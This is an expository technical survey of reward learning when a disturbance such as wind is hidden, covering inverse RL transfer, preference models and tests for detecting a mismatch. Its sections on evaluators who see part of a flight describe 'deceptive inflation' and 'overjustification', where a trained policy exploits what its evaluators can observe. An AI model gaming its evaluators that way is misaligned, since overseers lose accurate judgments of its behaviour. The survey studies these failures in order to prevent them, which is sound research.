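With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound multiplies the distance between the dynamics by 9,900. The returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if that distance is below about 0.02. Wind may therefore redirect at most 1 per cent of the probability to other next states, even in the worst state. In a deterministic simulator, any force that changes the next state gives the maximum distance of 2, even if it moves the craft by only a millimetre.

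Matching the expert's visits may also be impossible. If an expert in calm air always flies straight to the pad, a craft in strong wind may be unable to do the same. Viano and colleagues give a test based on the rank of a matrix, which determines whether a set of linear equations has a solution. The test can rule out a match but can't confirm one, because the solution might contain negative probabilities. For example, if two commands lead to the pad with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the equations can be solved for a success rate of 0.9, but no policy can achieve it.

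They also propose a robust version of the algorithm, which trains against the worst dynamics within a set distance of the learner's own. They report that it performed more stably than the standard version when the dynamics differed.

### Why a small breeze can break the guarantee

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that inferring the reward in the expert's own environment and then optimising it in the new one is not guaranteed in general to avoid these problems, however small the change in dynamics.

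Suppose a straight descent in calm air ends on the pad with probability 0.9 and on open ground with probability 0.1. One reward gives a straight descent 10 points if it ends on the pad and 0 if it ends on open ground. Another gives it 0 points for the pad and 90 for open ground. A straight descent averages 9 points under either reward, so a pilot would behave the same way under both. If a breeze changes the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11, the averages become 8.9 and 9.9. If the pilot could instead climb away for exactly 9 points, climbing would now be better under the first reward and descending would be better under the second.

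The second reward is the first plus ten times a hidden term, which subtracts 1 point for landing on the pad and adds 9 for landing on open ground. This term averages zero in calm air and 0.1 in the breeze. Because it averages zero in calm air, demonstrations there put no limit on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 10,000, the breeze would add an average of 1,000 points to a straight descent and outweigh everything else in the reward. A weaker breeze could have the same effect with a larger multiplier.

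Skalse and Abate call this kind of change an $S'$-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states $s'$ without changing the average. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring changes that leave the ranking of policies the same. If two sets of dynamics differ at all, two rewards that explain the same behaviour under the first can differ by the maximum of 1 under the second, whatever that behaviour is. This holds for perfectly rational demonstrators and for the usual noisy ones, even with unlimited data.

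The guarantees are weaker if the demonstrator was already misled about the dynamics. When a noisily rational person knows the dynamics and the algorithm models them correctly, the inferred reward at least ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate prove that if the algorithm is even slightly wrong about the dynamics the person has in mind, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed in any environment, including the original one. An error of 0.5 means the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

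This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, who assume that the reward has a fixed set of parameters, that the data identify them, and that behaviour changes smoothly with them. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state, and study the worst case. In the cart example, only the target is unknown, so the reward can't contain a hidden term with a huge multiplier.

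### When an inferred reward does transfer

One way to exclude these hidden terms is to attach rewards only to states, so that the pad is worth the same however the craft got there. Suppose another command in the example above reaches the pad with probability 0.6 in calm air. This command is worth 6 points if the pad is worth 10 and open ground nothing, but 36 if the pad is worth nothing and open ground 90. The pilot's choices would then reveal which reward is correct.

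Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this restriction. It trains a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from that of the current policy, and trains the policy to make this harder. The network contains the expression

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is the reward to carry over to other environments. The terms in $h$ absorb rewards for progress that cancel over a whole flight, like the changes in score in Lunar Lander.

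Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine when $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant, which makes it safe to use under any dynamics. If the true reward $r$ and the inferred reward $r'$ both depend only on the state and explain the same behaviour, then for some function $f$

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s') \mid s,a\big] - f(s).$$

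Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of $f$ after one step must be the same for every action. If the available actions lead to different enough states, only a constant $f$ has this property, and the reward transfers.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler condition for $\gamma$ close to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, then $P - I$ must have rank one less than the number of states. They call this necessary and sufficient, but it can't be sufficient. Suppose there are two states, and every action leads to either of them with probability one half. Then $P - I$ has the required rank of 1, but the actions make no difference, so behaviour gives no information about the reward. The proof averages the equation over the demonstrator's actions, which drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately.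 Restoring that requirement would involve comparing the transition matrices of different actions.

Wind creates a gap of this kind. If the wind is part of the state and no command affects it, $f$ can be any function of the wind, so the inferred reward may contain an arbitrary bonus for certain winds. This is harmless as long as the robot can't influence the wind it meets. But if the robot later flies where the wind weakens near the ground, as in Chowdhury and Joshi's simulator, it could collect a bonus for strong winds by staying high.

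These conditions are compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because they restrict the reward much more. A reward that depends only on position and speed can't include a penalty for fuel or effort, so if the pilot does care about fuel, the algorithm has to explain fuel-saving manoeuvres as a preference for certain places. The conditions also assume that the pilot knows the dynamics. In the first example, the reward depended only on where the craft landed, but the algorithm still got the pilot's preference backwards, concluding that the pilot preferred open ground.

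Demonstrations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity, according to a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite. A few flights in a light breeze would distinguish the two rewards for a straight descent, if the pilot knew about the breeze.

### From calm air to wind in Lunar Lander

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of transfer in practice in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Their algorithm, PIRO, alternates between improving a policy under the current reward and adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. It limits the size of each reward adjustment, which keeps training stable. PIRO also learns the reward directly. Some other methods learn the long-run value of actions and derive the reward from that, which can mix the training dynamics into the reward.

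Chen and colleagues inferred a reward in Lunar Lander without wind and then used it in a version with random wind. They describe the resulting policy as robust in general, with some failures. They support this with pictures of sample flights rather than a success rate, so it is hard to say how much the wind hurt performance. Comparing the policy with one trained in the same wind on the game's own reward would help separate the difficulty of flying in wind from faults in the inferred reward.

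Skalse and Abate show only that success can't be guaranteed, so even a high success rate would be consistent with their result. A reward with very large hidden terms would fit the calm demonstrations just as well, but PIRO is unlikely to find one because its limit on adjustments also discourages large rewards.

The algorithm may also learn a tilt penalty that is wrong for wind, a more ordinary error that is harder to rule out. Flights in calm air contain little evidence about how much the pilot dislikes tilt, and a reward tuned in still air can be wrong for the same reason.

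## Rewards learned from evaluators who cannot see the disturbance

A designer can also infer a reward by asking an evaluator to compare recorded flights. The evaluator doesn't fly the craft, so the misguided commands that distort demonstrations don't enter the data. But the evaluator often has to judge flights without knowing how windy it was.

### What a comparison reveals

The usual assumption, that the evaluator prefers the first of two flights with probability $p = \sigma(\beta(G_1 - G_2))$, is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, solving for the difference in returns gives

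$$G_1 - G_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a flight that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons against another has a return 2.2 points higher. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that unlimited comparisons determine the return of every flight up to a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the comparisons are enough to find it. This holds only if the evaluator sees everything that affects the return and the fitted reward can depend on everything that affects the evaluator's choice.

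In a constructed example where the second condition fails, a gentle policy misses its target by 0.1 in calm air and by 2.0 in wind. A strong policy misses by 0.2 in calm air and by 0.5 in wind. The evaluator can't see the wind and always prefers the run that ends closer to the target. The fitted reward depends only on the size of the commands, so it gives all gentle runs one score and all strong runs another.

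| Gentle runs in wind | Strong runs in wind | Gentle policy wins | Mean miss, gentle | Mean miss, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.05 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the gentle policy wins whenever it flies in calm air, which is 90 per cent of the time. The evaluator judges every pair correctly, but the data are confounded because the gentle policy flies in better weather, and the fitted reward credits the policy for it. This could easily happen if a team switched to the strong policy whenever the wind picked up. Measuring the misses wouldn't help, since the gentle policy also has the lower mean miss. Assigning policies to flights at random would help, unless the policies affect how much wind they meet, for example by staying in the air for longer.

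In the second row, which has equal weather, the comparisons are now tied even though the gentle policy's mean miss is three times as large, because a win by 0.1 counts as much as a loss by 1.5. If wind affects a share $q$ of all runs, the gentle policy wins a share $1-q$ of the comparisons, but its mean miss is smaller only if $q$ is below about 6 per cent. When $q$ is between about 6 and 50 per cent, the gentle policy wins most comparisons despite having the larger mean miss.

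A less consistent evaluator would provide more information about the size of the misses. If the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$ and the return was minus the miss, large differences in miss would produce more lopsided choices than small ones. The gentle policy would win only 36 per cent of comparisons in equal weather. It would still win 55 per cent in the confounded data, so noise in the choices doesn't remove the confounding.

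### Hidden context and missing features

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the fitted reward. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard fit ranks alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each alternative by its average probability of being chosen over another, with all pairs weighted equally.

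This ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds noise to each alternative independently and with the same distribution. Wind doesn't do this in the example, since it adds 1.9 to the gentle policy's miss and only 0.3 to the strong one's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. For example, if the gentle policy missed by 0.55 in wind instead of 2.0, a consistent evaluator would make exactly the same choices. But with calm and wind equally common, the gentle policy would now have the lower mean miss, 0.325 against 0.35.

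In one of their tests, the alternatives are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, the utility equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either double the number or zero, with equal probability. The average utility therefore rises up to 1, but the Borda formula gives 0.79 a score of about 0.89 and 1 a score of only about 0.55. The standard fit closely followed the Borda count. Because the fit depends on how often an alternative wins and not on by how much, it wrongly favours the safer alternative here, but in the wind example it can favour a policy with occasional large misses.

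Their alternative method fits a distribution of utilities to each option instead of a single score. It also gives an $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the observed features explain. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged by people for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The $r^2$ was 0.89 and 0.77 on the two sets separately, but 0.53 on the mixture. A designer can treat a low $r^2$ as a sign that something is missing, but either wind or disagreement between evaluators could produce it.

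A year earlier, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) had shown that a robot can fail at its task when its learned reward lacks a relevant feature. In one simulated task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, which depends on what happens to the food. When the learned reward's inputs included all the relevant features, the policy succeeded in 97.3 per cent of attempts. When the inputs left out the food, success fell to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

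A policy trained on the true reward also did not observe the food, yet it succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts. The robot's sensors were therefore sufficient for the task, and by the diagnostic order above, the learned reward was at fault. It gave too much weight to the distance to the mouth, and to joint angles and commands that merely correlated with success.

Complete observations don't guarantee a good reward. In another of their feeding experiments, the reward model had all the information it needed and predicted 97.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy succeeded in only 60.3 per cent of attempts. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. A high score on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence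 of how a policy will behave once it optimises the reward.

In both studies, the learning algorithm lacked information that affected the preferences. Later work has also examined evaluators who lack information themselves, and has started to bound the resulting errors.

### Evaluators who see part of a flight

Lang and colleagues describe the evaluator's beliefs with a matrix $\mathbf{B}$. It has a row for each possible recording and a column for each possible flight, and the entry $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to flight $\vec s$ after seeing recording $\vec o$. The evaluator's estimate of the return is the average over the row:

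$$(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s).$$

The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these estimates in place of the true returns. An algorithm that assumes the evaluator saw everything will therefore learn the estimates, and training will favour flights that look good on the recording.

The estimate can be too high or too low. A lander that correctly leans into a wind that the video doesn't show may look sloppy, so the evaluator underestimates it. Let $\bar E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation and $\bar E^-$ its average underestimation. If $J$ is its average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average estimated return, then

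$$\bar E^+ - \bar E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J.$$

If the policy that training favours differs in true return from the best one, it has a lower $J$ but at least as high a $J_{\text{obs}}$, so the right-hand side is larger for it. Its overestimation must then be higher than the best policy's, or its underestimation lower. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that at least one must occur whenever each flight always produces the same recording. Neither requires the policy to intend anything. A lander shows overjustification if it stays upright because tilting would look sloppy, and drifts off the pad as a result.

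### A translation into a landing task

Lang and colleagues illustrate these failures mainly with a software agent that hides error messages. One of their abstract examples, in which a policy hides an unlucky start, translates well into a control task. The version here uses a new story and new numbers.

A craft with a camera starts in calm air or in wind. Each stage of flight in calm air produces pictures and is worth 2 points, while each stage in wind strains the craft and is worth −10 points. A craft that starts in calm air lands after one stage. A craft that starts in wind can land after one stage or spend a second stage in the calm air behind a ridge before landing. Some craft never take off, which is worth 0 points. The evaluator sees a video that shows only whether the craft is in the air, and believes with probability 0.8 that a one-stage flight started in calm air.

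| Flight | Video | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in calm air | Short flight | 2 | −0.4 |
| Starts in wind, lands at once | Short flight | −10 | −0.4 |
| Starts in wind, then goes behind the ridge | Long flight | −8 | −8 |
| Stays on the ground | No flight | 0 | 0 |

Going behind the ridge is actually 2 points better than landing at once. But only craft that started in wind make long flights, so the evaluator infers the bad start from the longer flight. It rates going behind the ridge 7.6 points lower than landing at once, and the trained policy learns to land at once. This is deceptive inflation, since the evaluator overestimates the immediate landings by 9.6 points.

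Reversing the signs gives overjustification. Suppose the wind helps and adds 10 points, while a stage in calm air loses 2. A craft that starts in wind scores 10 if it lands at once and 8 if it spends a stage behind the ridge. But the evaluator rates short flights at 0.4 and long ones at 8, so the policy learns to waste a stage behind the ridge, which shows the evaluator that the flight started in wind.

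An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would estimate its average return correctly, even without seeing the wind. Lang and colleagues prove this but consider such an evaluator unrealistic. In practice, evaluators make their comparisons before the resulting policy exists.

### What remains ambiguous

If the designer knows $\mathbf{B}$, the algorithm can look for a return function that explains the choices given what the evaluator believed. This may still leave several candidates. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that turns a reward function into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ produces the same choice probabilities as the true $G$ exactly when

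$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

The constant $c$ is harmless. The term $G'$ can be any change in returns that a change in the reward could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every recording.

In the landing task with a belief of 0.8, any nonzero change to the reward alters the evaluator's ratings, so modelling the evaluator's beliefs recovers the right reward. This fails with a belief of 0.5. The evaluator then rates short flights at −4 and long ones at −8, and would give the same ratings if wind were worth 2 points and calm air −10. The original reward favours going behind the ridge, while the alternative favours landing at once, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

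Being near this point is also a problem. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the constant in this bound can be large. If the evaluator's true belief is 0.8 and the algorithm assumes 0.78, it infers that calm air is worth 2.4 points instead of 2. If the true belief is 0.55 and the algorithm assumes 0.53, it infers 6 points.

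Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator in four variants of their software tasks. The standard method never found the optimal policy. An algorithm given a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four and failed in the fourth because of remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the successful cases, which they attribute to luck.

### Beliefs about features

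Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible flight. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the craft reached the pad. Each flight $\xi$ has a true strength $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ for every feature $\omega$, and the person values the feature at $R_\omega$. The true return and the evaluator's estimate are then

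$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi) R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o) R_\omega,$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature to be present after seeing recording $o$.

In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The people evaluating it on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the algorithm had been given the evaluators' beliefs, it could have treated their approval as evidence that grasping is good and stopped rewarding the hand for hovering in front of the ball.

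Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return. This holds, for example, if every combination of feature strengths that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator would believe occurred in some recording. Hidden wind can easily violate this condition. Suppose one feature is "leaned because the wind required it". An evaluator who never suspects wind always gives this feature a strength of zero, so the value they place on it never affects their choices. Even a perfect model of this evaluator can't reveal how much they would accept leaning in wind. To find out, someone has to show them the wind or ask them about it.

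The designer may not need the evaluator's exact features. A larger belief model is enough if it is complete and can represent every return function and feedback pattern that the true model allows. Lang and Forré say that such a model covers the true one. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and they call this proposal preliminary. Completeness is also harder to achieve with a larger model, because the feedback must determine the values of more features.

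### From model error to reward error

The learning algorithm may misestimate the hidden state even if the evaluator judges it as well as anyone could. Zolnouri and Cayci study an algorithm that receives only the observations and commands from each flight and estimates the hidden state with a learned model. They assume that people choose according to the beliefs the true model would give for the same history, so the only systematic error is in the algorithm's model.

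An error in this model shifts the belief at every update and, through features such as the estimated time in wind, the fitted reward. Whether the belief errors build up depends on how quickly the system forgets its past. Zolnouri and Cayci measure this with the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same command:

$$\kappa_P = \min_{s,s',a} \sum_x \min\{P(x\mid s,a),\, P(x\mid s',a)\}.$$

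If $\kappa_P$ is 1, the next state doesn't depend on the present one. If it is 0, two states exist whose successors have nothing in common. They define $\kappa_\Phi$ in the same way for the observations that different states produce, and take both minimums over all the models under consideration. Their result requires

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

The average error in the belief at step $t$ is then at most

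$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\; B\left(\delta_\Phi + \frac{3-2\kappa_\Phi}{2}\,\delta_P\right).$$

Here $\delta_P$ and $\delta_\Phi$ are the parameter errors in the dynamics model and the sensor model, and $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the features in both models. The belief error is a distance that ranges from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs that don't overlap.

For example, let $\kappa_P = 0.8$, $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, $B = 1$ and both parameter errors be 0.01. Then $\alpha = 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$. Each update adds an error of at most $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$, and the total error never exceeds $0.02/(1-0.5) = 0.04$, however long the flight lasts.

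The bound on the reward error has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the second part, which grows roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving it requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter.

The constants are also large. The reward theorem needs a limit on the average belief error that holds for all the recorded flights at once, and in the numerical case this limit is at least 0.08. The formula implies that, even without sampling error, the limit must be below about 0.04 for the theorem to improve on the initial assumption that the true and fitted reward weights both lie within a known range. The theorem shows where the errors come from but gives little idea of how large they would be for a particular craft.

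### Why steady wind falls outside the guarantee

Suppose the wind blows either left or right and reverses with probability $q$ at each step. Under the same command, a state with left wind and a state with right wind can share at most $2q$ of their next-state probability, so $\kappa_P$ is at most $2q$. As $q$ falls towards 0, the wind becomes constant over the flight, $\kappa_P$ also falls towards 0, and $\alpha$ approaches $4 - 3\kappa_\Phi$. This limit is 1 if the sensors reveal nothing about the state, and more than 1 otherwise.

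Payload and a misaligned thruster therefore fall outside the guarantee, and slowly changing turbulence usually does too. In Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket simulator, turbulence at consecutive decisions has a correlation of at least about 0.93. In the two-valued version, this means $\kappa_P \leq 0.07$, so with $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, $\alpha$ would be at least 2.3. Bringing $\alpha$ below 1 would require $\kappa_\Phi$ above 0.97, where the sensors would provide almost no information.

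Better sensors make the condition harder to meet because the proof must allow for an informative observation magnifying a small difference between two beliefs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for systems that forget slowly or are almost deterministic.

In practice, a constant disturbance is often the easiest kind to estimate, because every observation adds evidence about the same quantity. In the cart example, one exact step is enough to find the force. If the learner believes that $a$ is 0.6 when it is 0.5, it estimates a force of 0.9 instead of 1 at $x = 1$, and repeating the calculation there doesn't increase the error. Estimating a steady wind may therefore work well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

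### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Evaluators may also misjudge how well the agent will cope with the disturbance. Flying close to a cliff saves time if the craft can repeat the path accurately, but the flight is a bad example to learn from if gusts will push the craft off course. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge each action by its advantage under the policy they imagine the agent will follow. The advantage is how much better the action is than what that policy would do on average. The discounted sum of these advantages replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula.

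They compare the evaluator's beliefs with ideal ones, which lead to the best policy that training can produce from the given pairs of recordings. Suppose the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$. If the choices contain no noise, each recording shows a single step, and training produces a deterministic policy that respects every choice, the average return falls by at most

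$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100\delta$. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues replace $\delta$ with the largest one. However, an evaluator may overrate one action and underrate the alternative. The two errors then add up, so the argument supports only a bound twice as large.

The paper also includes a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes took a random action, and the simulated evaluator had a belief about how often it did. The table shows the average return after training.

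| Actual share of random actions | Evaluator believes there are none | Evaluator believes the actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was very unreliable, because an evaluator who expected perfect control taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. But when 10 per cent of the agent's actions were random, the overconfident evaluator produced the better policy. Gusts, like random actions, stop the craft from doing what the policy commanded, so an evaluator who assumes still air is in a similar position to the overconfident one. A steady wind is different because a policy can learn to compensate for it.

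Dandekar and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs. One group watched a video of a car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

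Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driving did ($p = 0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no video. The analysis excluded 121 of the 259 participants and every answer that participants weren't extremely confident about. The study supports the claim that beliefs about an agent can change preferences, but it gives little evidence of how strongly they do so in ordinary data collection.

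Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative sample of the current policy's behaviour before asking for comparisons. When a disturbance is hidden, the sample also has to cover the conditions in which the agent will work, and the evaluator needs to know the conditions behind each example. Videos from calm days would make the craft look more capable than it is in wind. An evaluator who sees crashes without being told about the wind could conclude that the craft is clumsy everywhere and prefer needless caution in calm air.

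## Detecting the mismatch

Someone has to notice the wind before anyone can tell evaluators about it. The procedure here is to check the dynamics first, then the policy's behaviour, then the reward's ranking of trajectories, and finally to search for policies that earn a high return in an unexpected way. The tests come from separate fields, and no single test can show that a hidden disturbance has made a reward misspecified.

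### Comparing predicted and observed motion

The engineer takes a recorded step, predicts the next state with the designer's model and subtracts the prediction from the state that followed. The difference is the residual. For the cart in the worked example, it is

$$e_t = x_{t+1} - ax_t - u_t,$$

which equals the hidden force plus any noise. Without a force, the residuals average zero.

Suppose the force is 0.1 and the noise is independent at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The number of steps needed to detect the force is

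$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 196.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a force of this size. The force of 1 in the worked example would take about two steps to detect. Correlated noise requires far more data. If the correlation from one step to the next were 0.93, as in some of Chowdhury and Joshi's turbulence, and fell by the same factor with each further step, detection would take about 5,400 steps instead of 196.

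An engineer who repeats this test after every step will sooner or later get a false alarm. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes two older methods for data that arrive continuously. The sequential probability ratio test compares how likely the data are with and without the force, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. If the direction of the force is known, this takes about 95 steps on average when the force is present and 67 when it is absent, compared with 155 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. CUSUM adds up deviations from a target value, which helps catch a force that starts mid-flight.

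A large residual doesn't always mean there is a force. If the cart's position sensor reads 0.2 too high, the residual averages 0.1 even with no force. A wrong value of $a$ also distorts the residual. The error discussed earlier, using 0.6 instead of 0.5, would hide a force of 0.1 when the cart is at 1. Driving the cart to several positions would reveal the wrong value of $a$, but the faulty sensor would still look like a constant force.

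A real force may be too small to require a different reward. The cart's original reward is acceptable for forces up to 0.1, so the engineer who collected 196 steps would have found a harmless disturbance.

In larger systems, a neural network can make the predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses a recurrent network to predict the next states from earlier ones, then measures the distance between the predicted and observed states. Its benchmarks include wind from either side, changed gravity and several sensor faults. Such a network must be trained on flights without the disturbance. If every training flight had the same misaligned thruster, the network would learn the fault as normal motion. Comparing the observed motion with the designer's simulator avoids this problem.

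For each sensor channel, DEEDEE takes a short window of readings and computes their mean and how similar the last reading is to the others, without making any predictions. Aljaafari and colleagues report accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong alternatives, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. But the detector uses only the observed states, and a good controller can keep those normal despite a disturbance. A cart with integral action rests on the mark with or without the force, so after it has settled only the command differs. The residual would still be 1 because it includes the command.

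### Testing behaviour in known disturbances

Next, the team flies the policy and checks every flight against the stated expectations instead of the return. It should set the disturbance where possible, record it otherwise, and report the results for each condition separately. Suppose a policy lands on the pad in 98 per cent of calm flights and 20 per cent of windy ones. If one flight in ten is windy, its overall success rate is 90.2 per cent. A designer who wanted nine landings in ten might accept that figure without learning that the policy usually misses the pad in wind.

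Rare failures take many flights to detect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes in less than 2 per cent of flights, a team needs 149 crash-free flights in every condition that the limit covers.

For the cart, the team can vary the force and find the level at which each controller exceeds the permitted 0.1. The regulator exceeds it at a force of about 0.06, and the memoryless policy that was trained with the force present exceeds it at a force of 0.1. The controller with integral action never exceeds it, as long as the motor is strong enough. The first two controllers correctly fail the test, but the team still needs the comparison of returns described earlier to tell whether the model or the reward is wrong.

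Passing a test covers only the disturbances that somebody thought to test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, suggests using programs that generate critical scenarios as a first step towards validating rewards automatically. A program that searches only for failures will mostly find winds too strong for any controller. To find faults in the reward, it should search for winds in which the craft earns a high return but still violates an expectation.

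### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

The third test needs no training. A person ranks a set of trajectories, someone computes their returns, and the two rankings should agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

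$P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number ordered oppositely. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it equals the plain Kendall rank correlation, $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$.

The items can also be distributions over trajectories, which allows a test of attitudes to risk. In one of their examples, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but most people would choose the parked car. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67.

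The three controllers from the worked example can be compared in the same way, at rest and under the force of 1:

| Controller | Distance from the mark | Person's rank | Cost per step | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral action | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Memoryless policy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LQR for $w = 0$ | 1.62 | 3 | 2.76 | 2 |

The two rankings agree only on the order of the last two carts, so the correlation is $(1-2)/3 = -1/3$. With the penalty on changes in the command, they agree on all three pairs and the correlation is 1. Without the force, all three carts rest on the mark with zero penalty. Every pair is then tied in both rankings and the formula gives zero divided by zero, so a designer who tests only in still air can't tell whether the rankings agree when the force is present.

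A score of 1 can also be misleading. With an effort penalty of 1 instead of 4, the controllers have costs of 1, 1.25 and 2.65 in the order of the table, which matches the person's ranking. But the lowest-cost resting point is at 0.4, still outside the designer's limit. A fourth controller that rests there has a cost of 0.8, and adding it lowers the score to 0.67. The set therefore has to include a controller close to the one that maximises the reward, which usually means training at least one policy on that reward.

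A score below 1 doesn't prove misspecification either. The reward's ranking may differ from the person's only on which of two crashes is worse, and this need not change the optimal policy. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it's worth checking which pairs the two rankings order differently.

### Choosing the trajectories

Muslimani and colleagues recommend using diverse trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. To cover hidden disturbances, the set should also include flights in wind.

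They also prove that potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding rewards for progress that cancel over a trajectory, can change the score unless the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. In Lunar Lander without discounting, for example, a craft that starts with a stronger push has more speed to lose, so it earns more points for an otherwise identical landing. Two flights should therefore start with the same push if their returns are to be compared.

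### What the user studies found

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions for the grid world. They picked the one that produced better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Average workload on a seven-point scale was 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study didn't test what happens when a person ranks trajectories badly.

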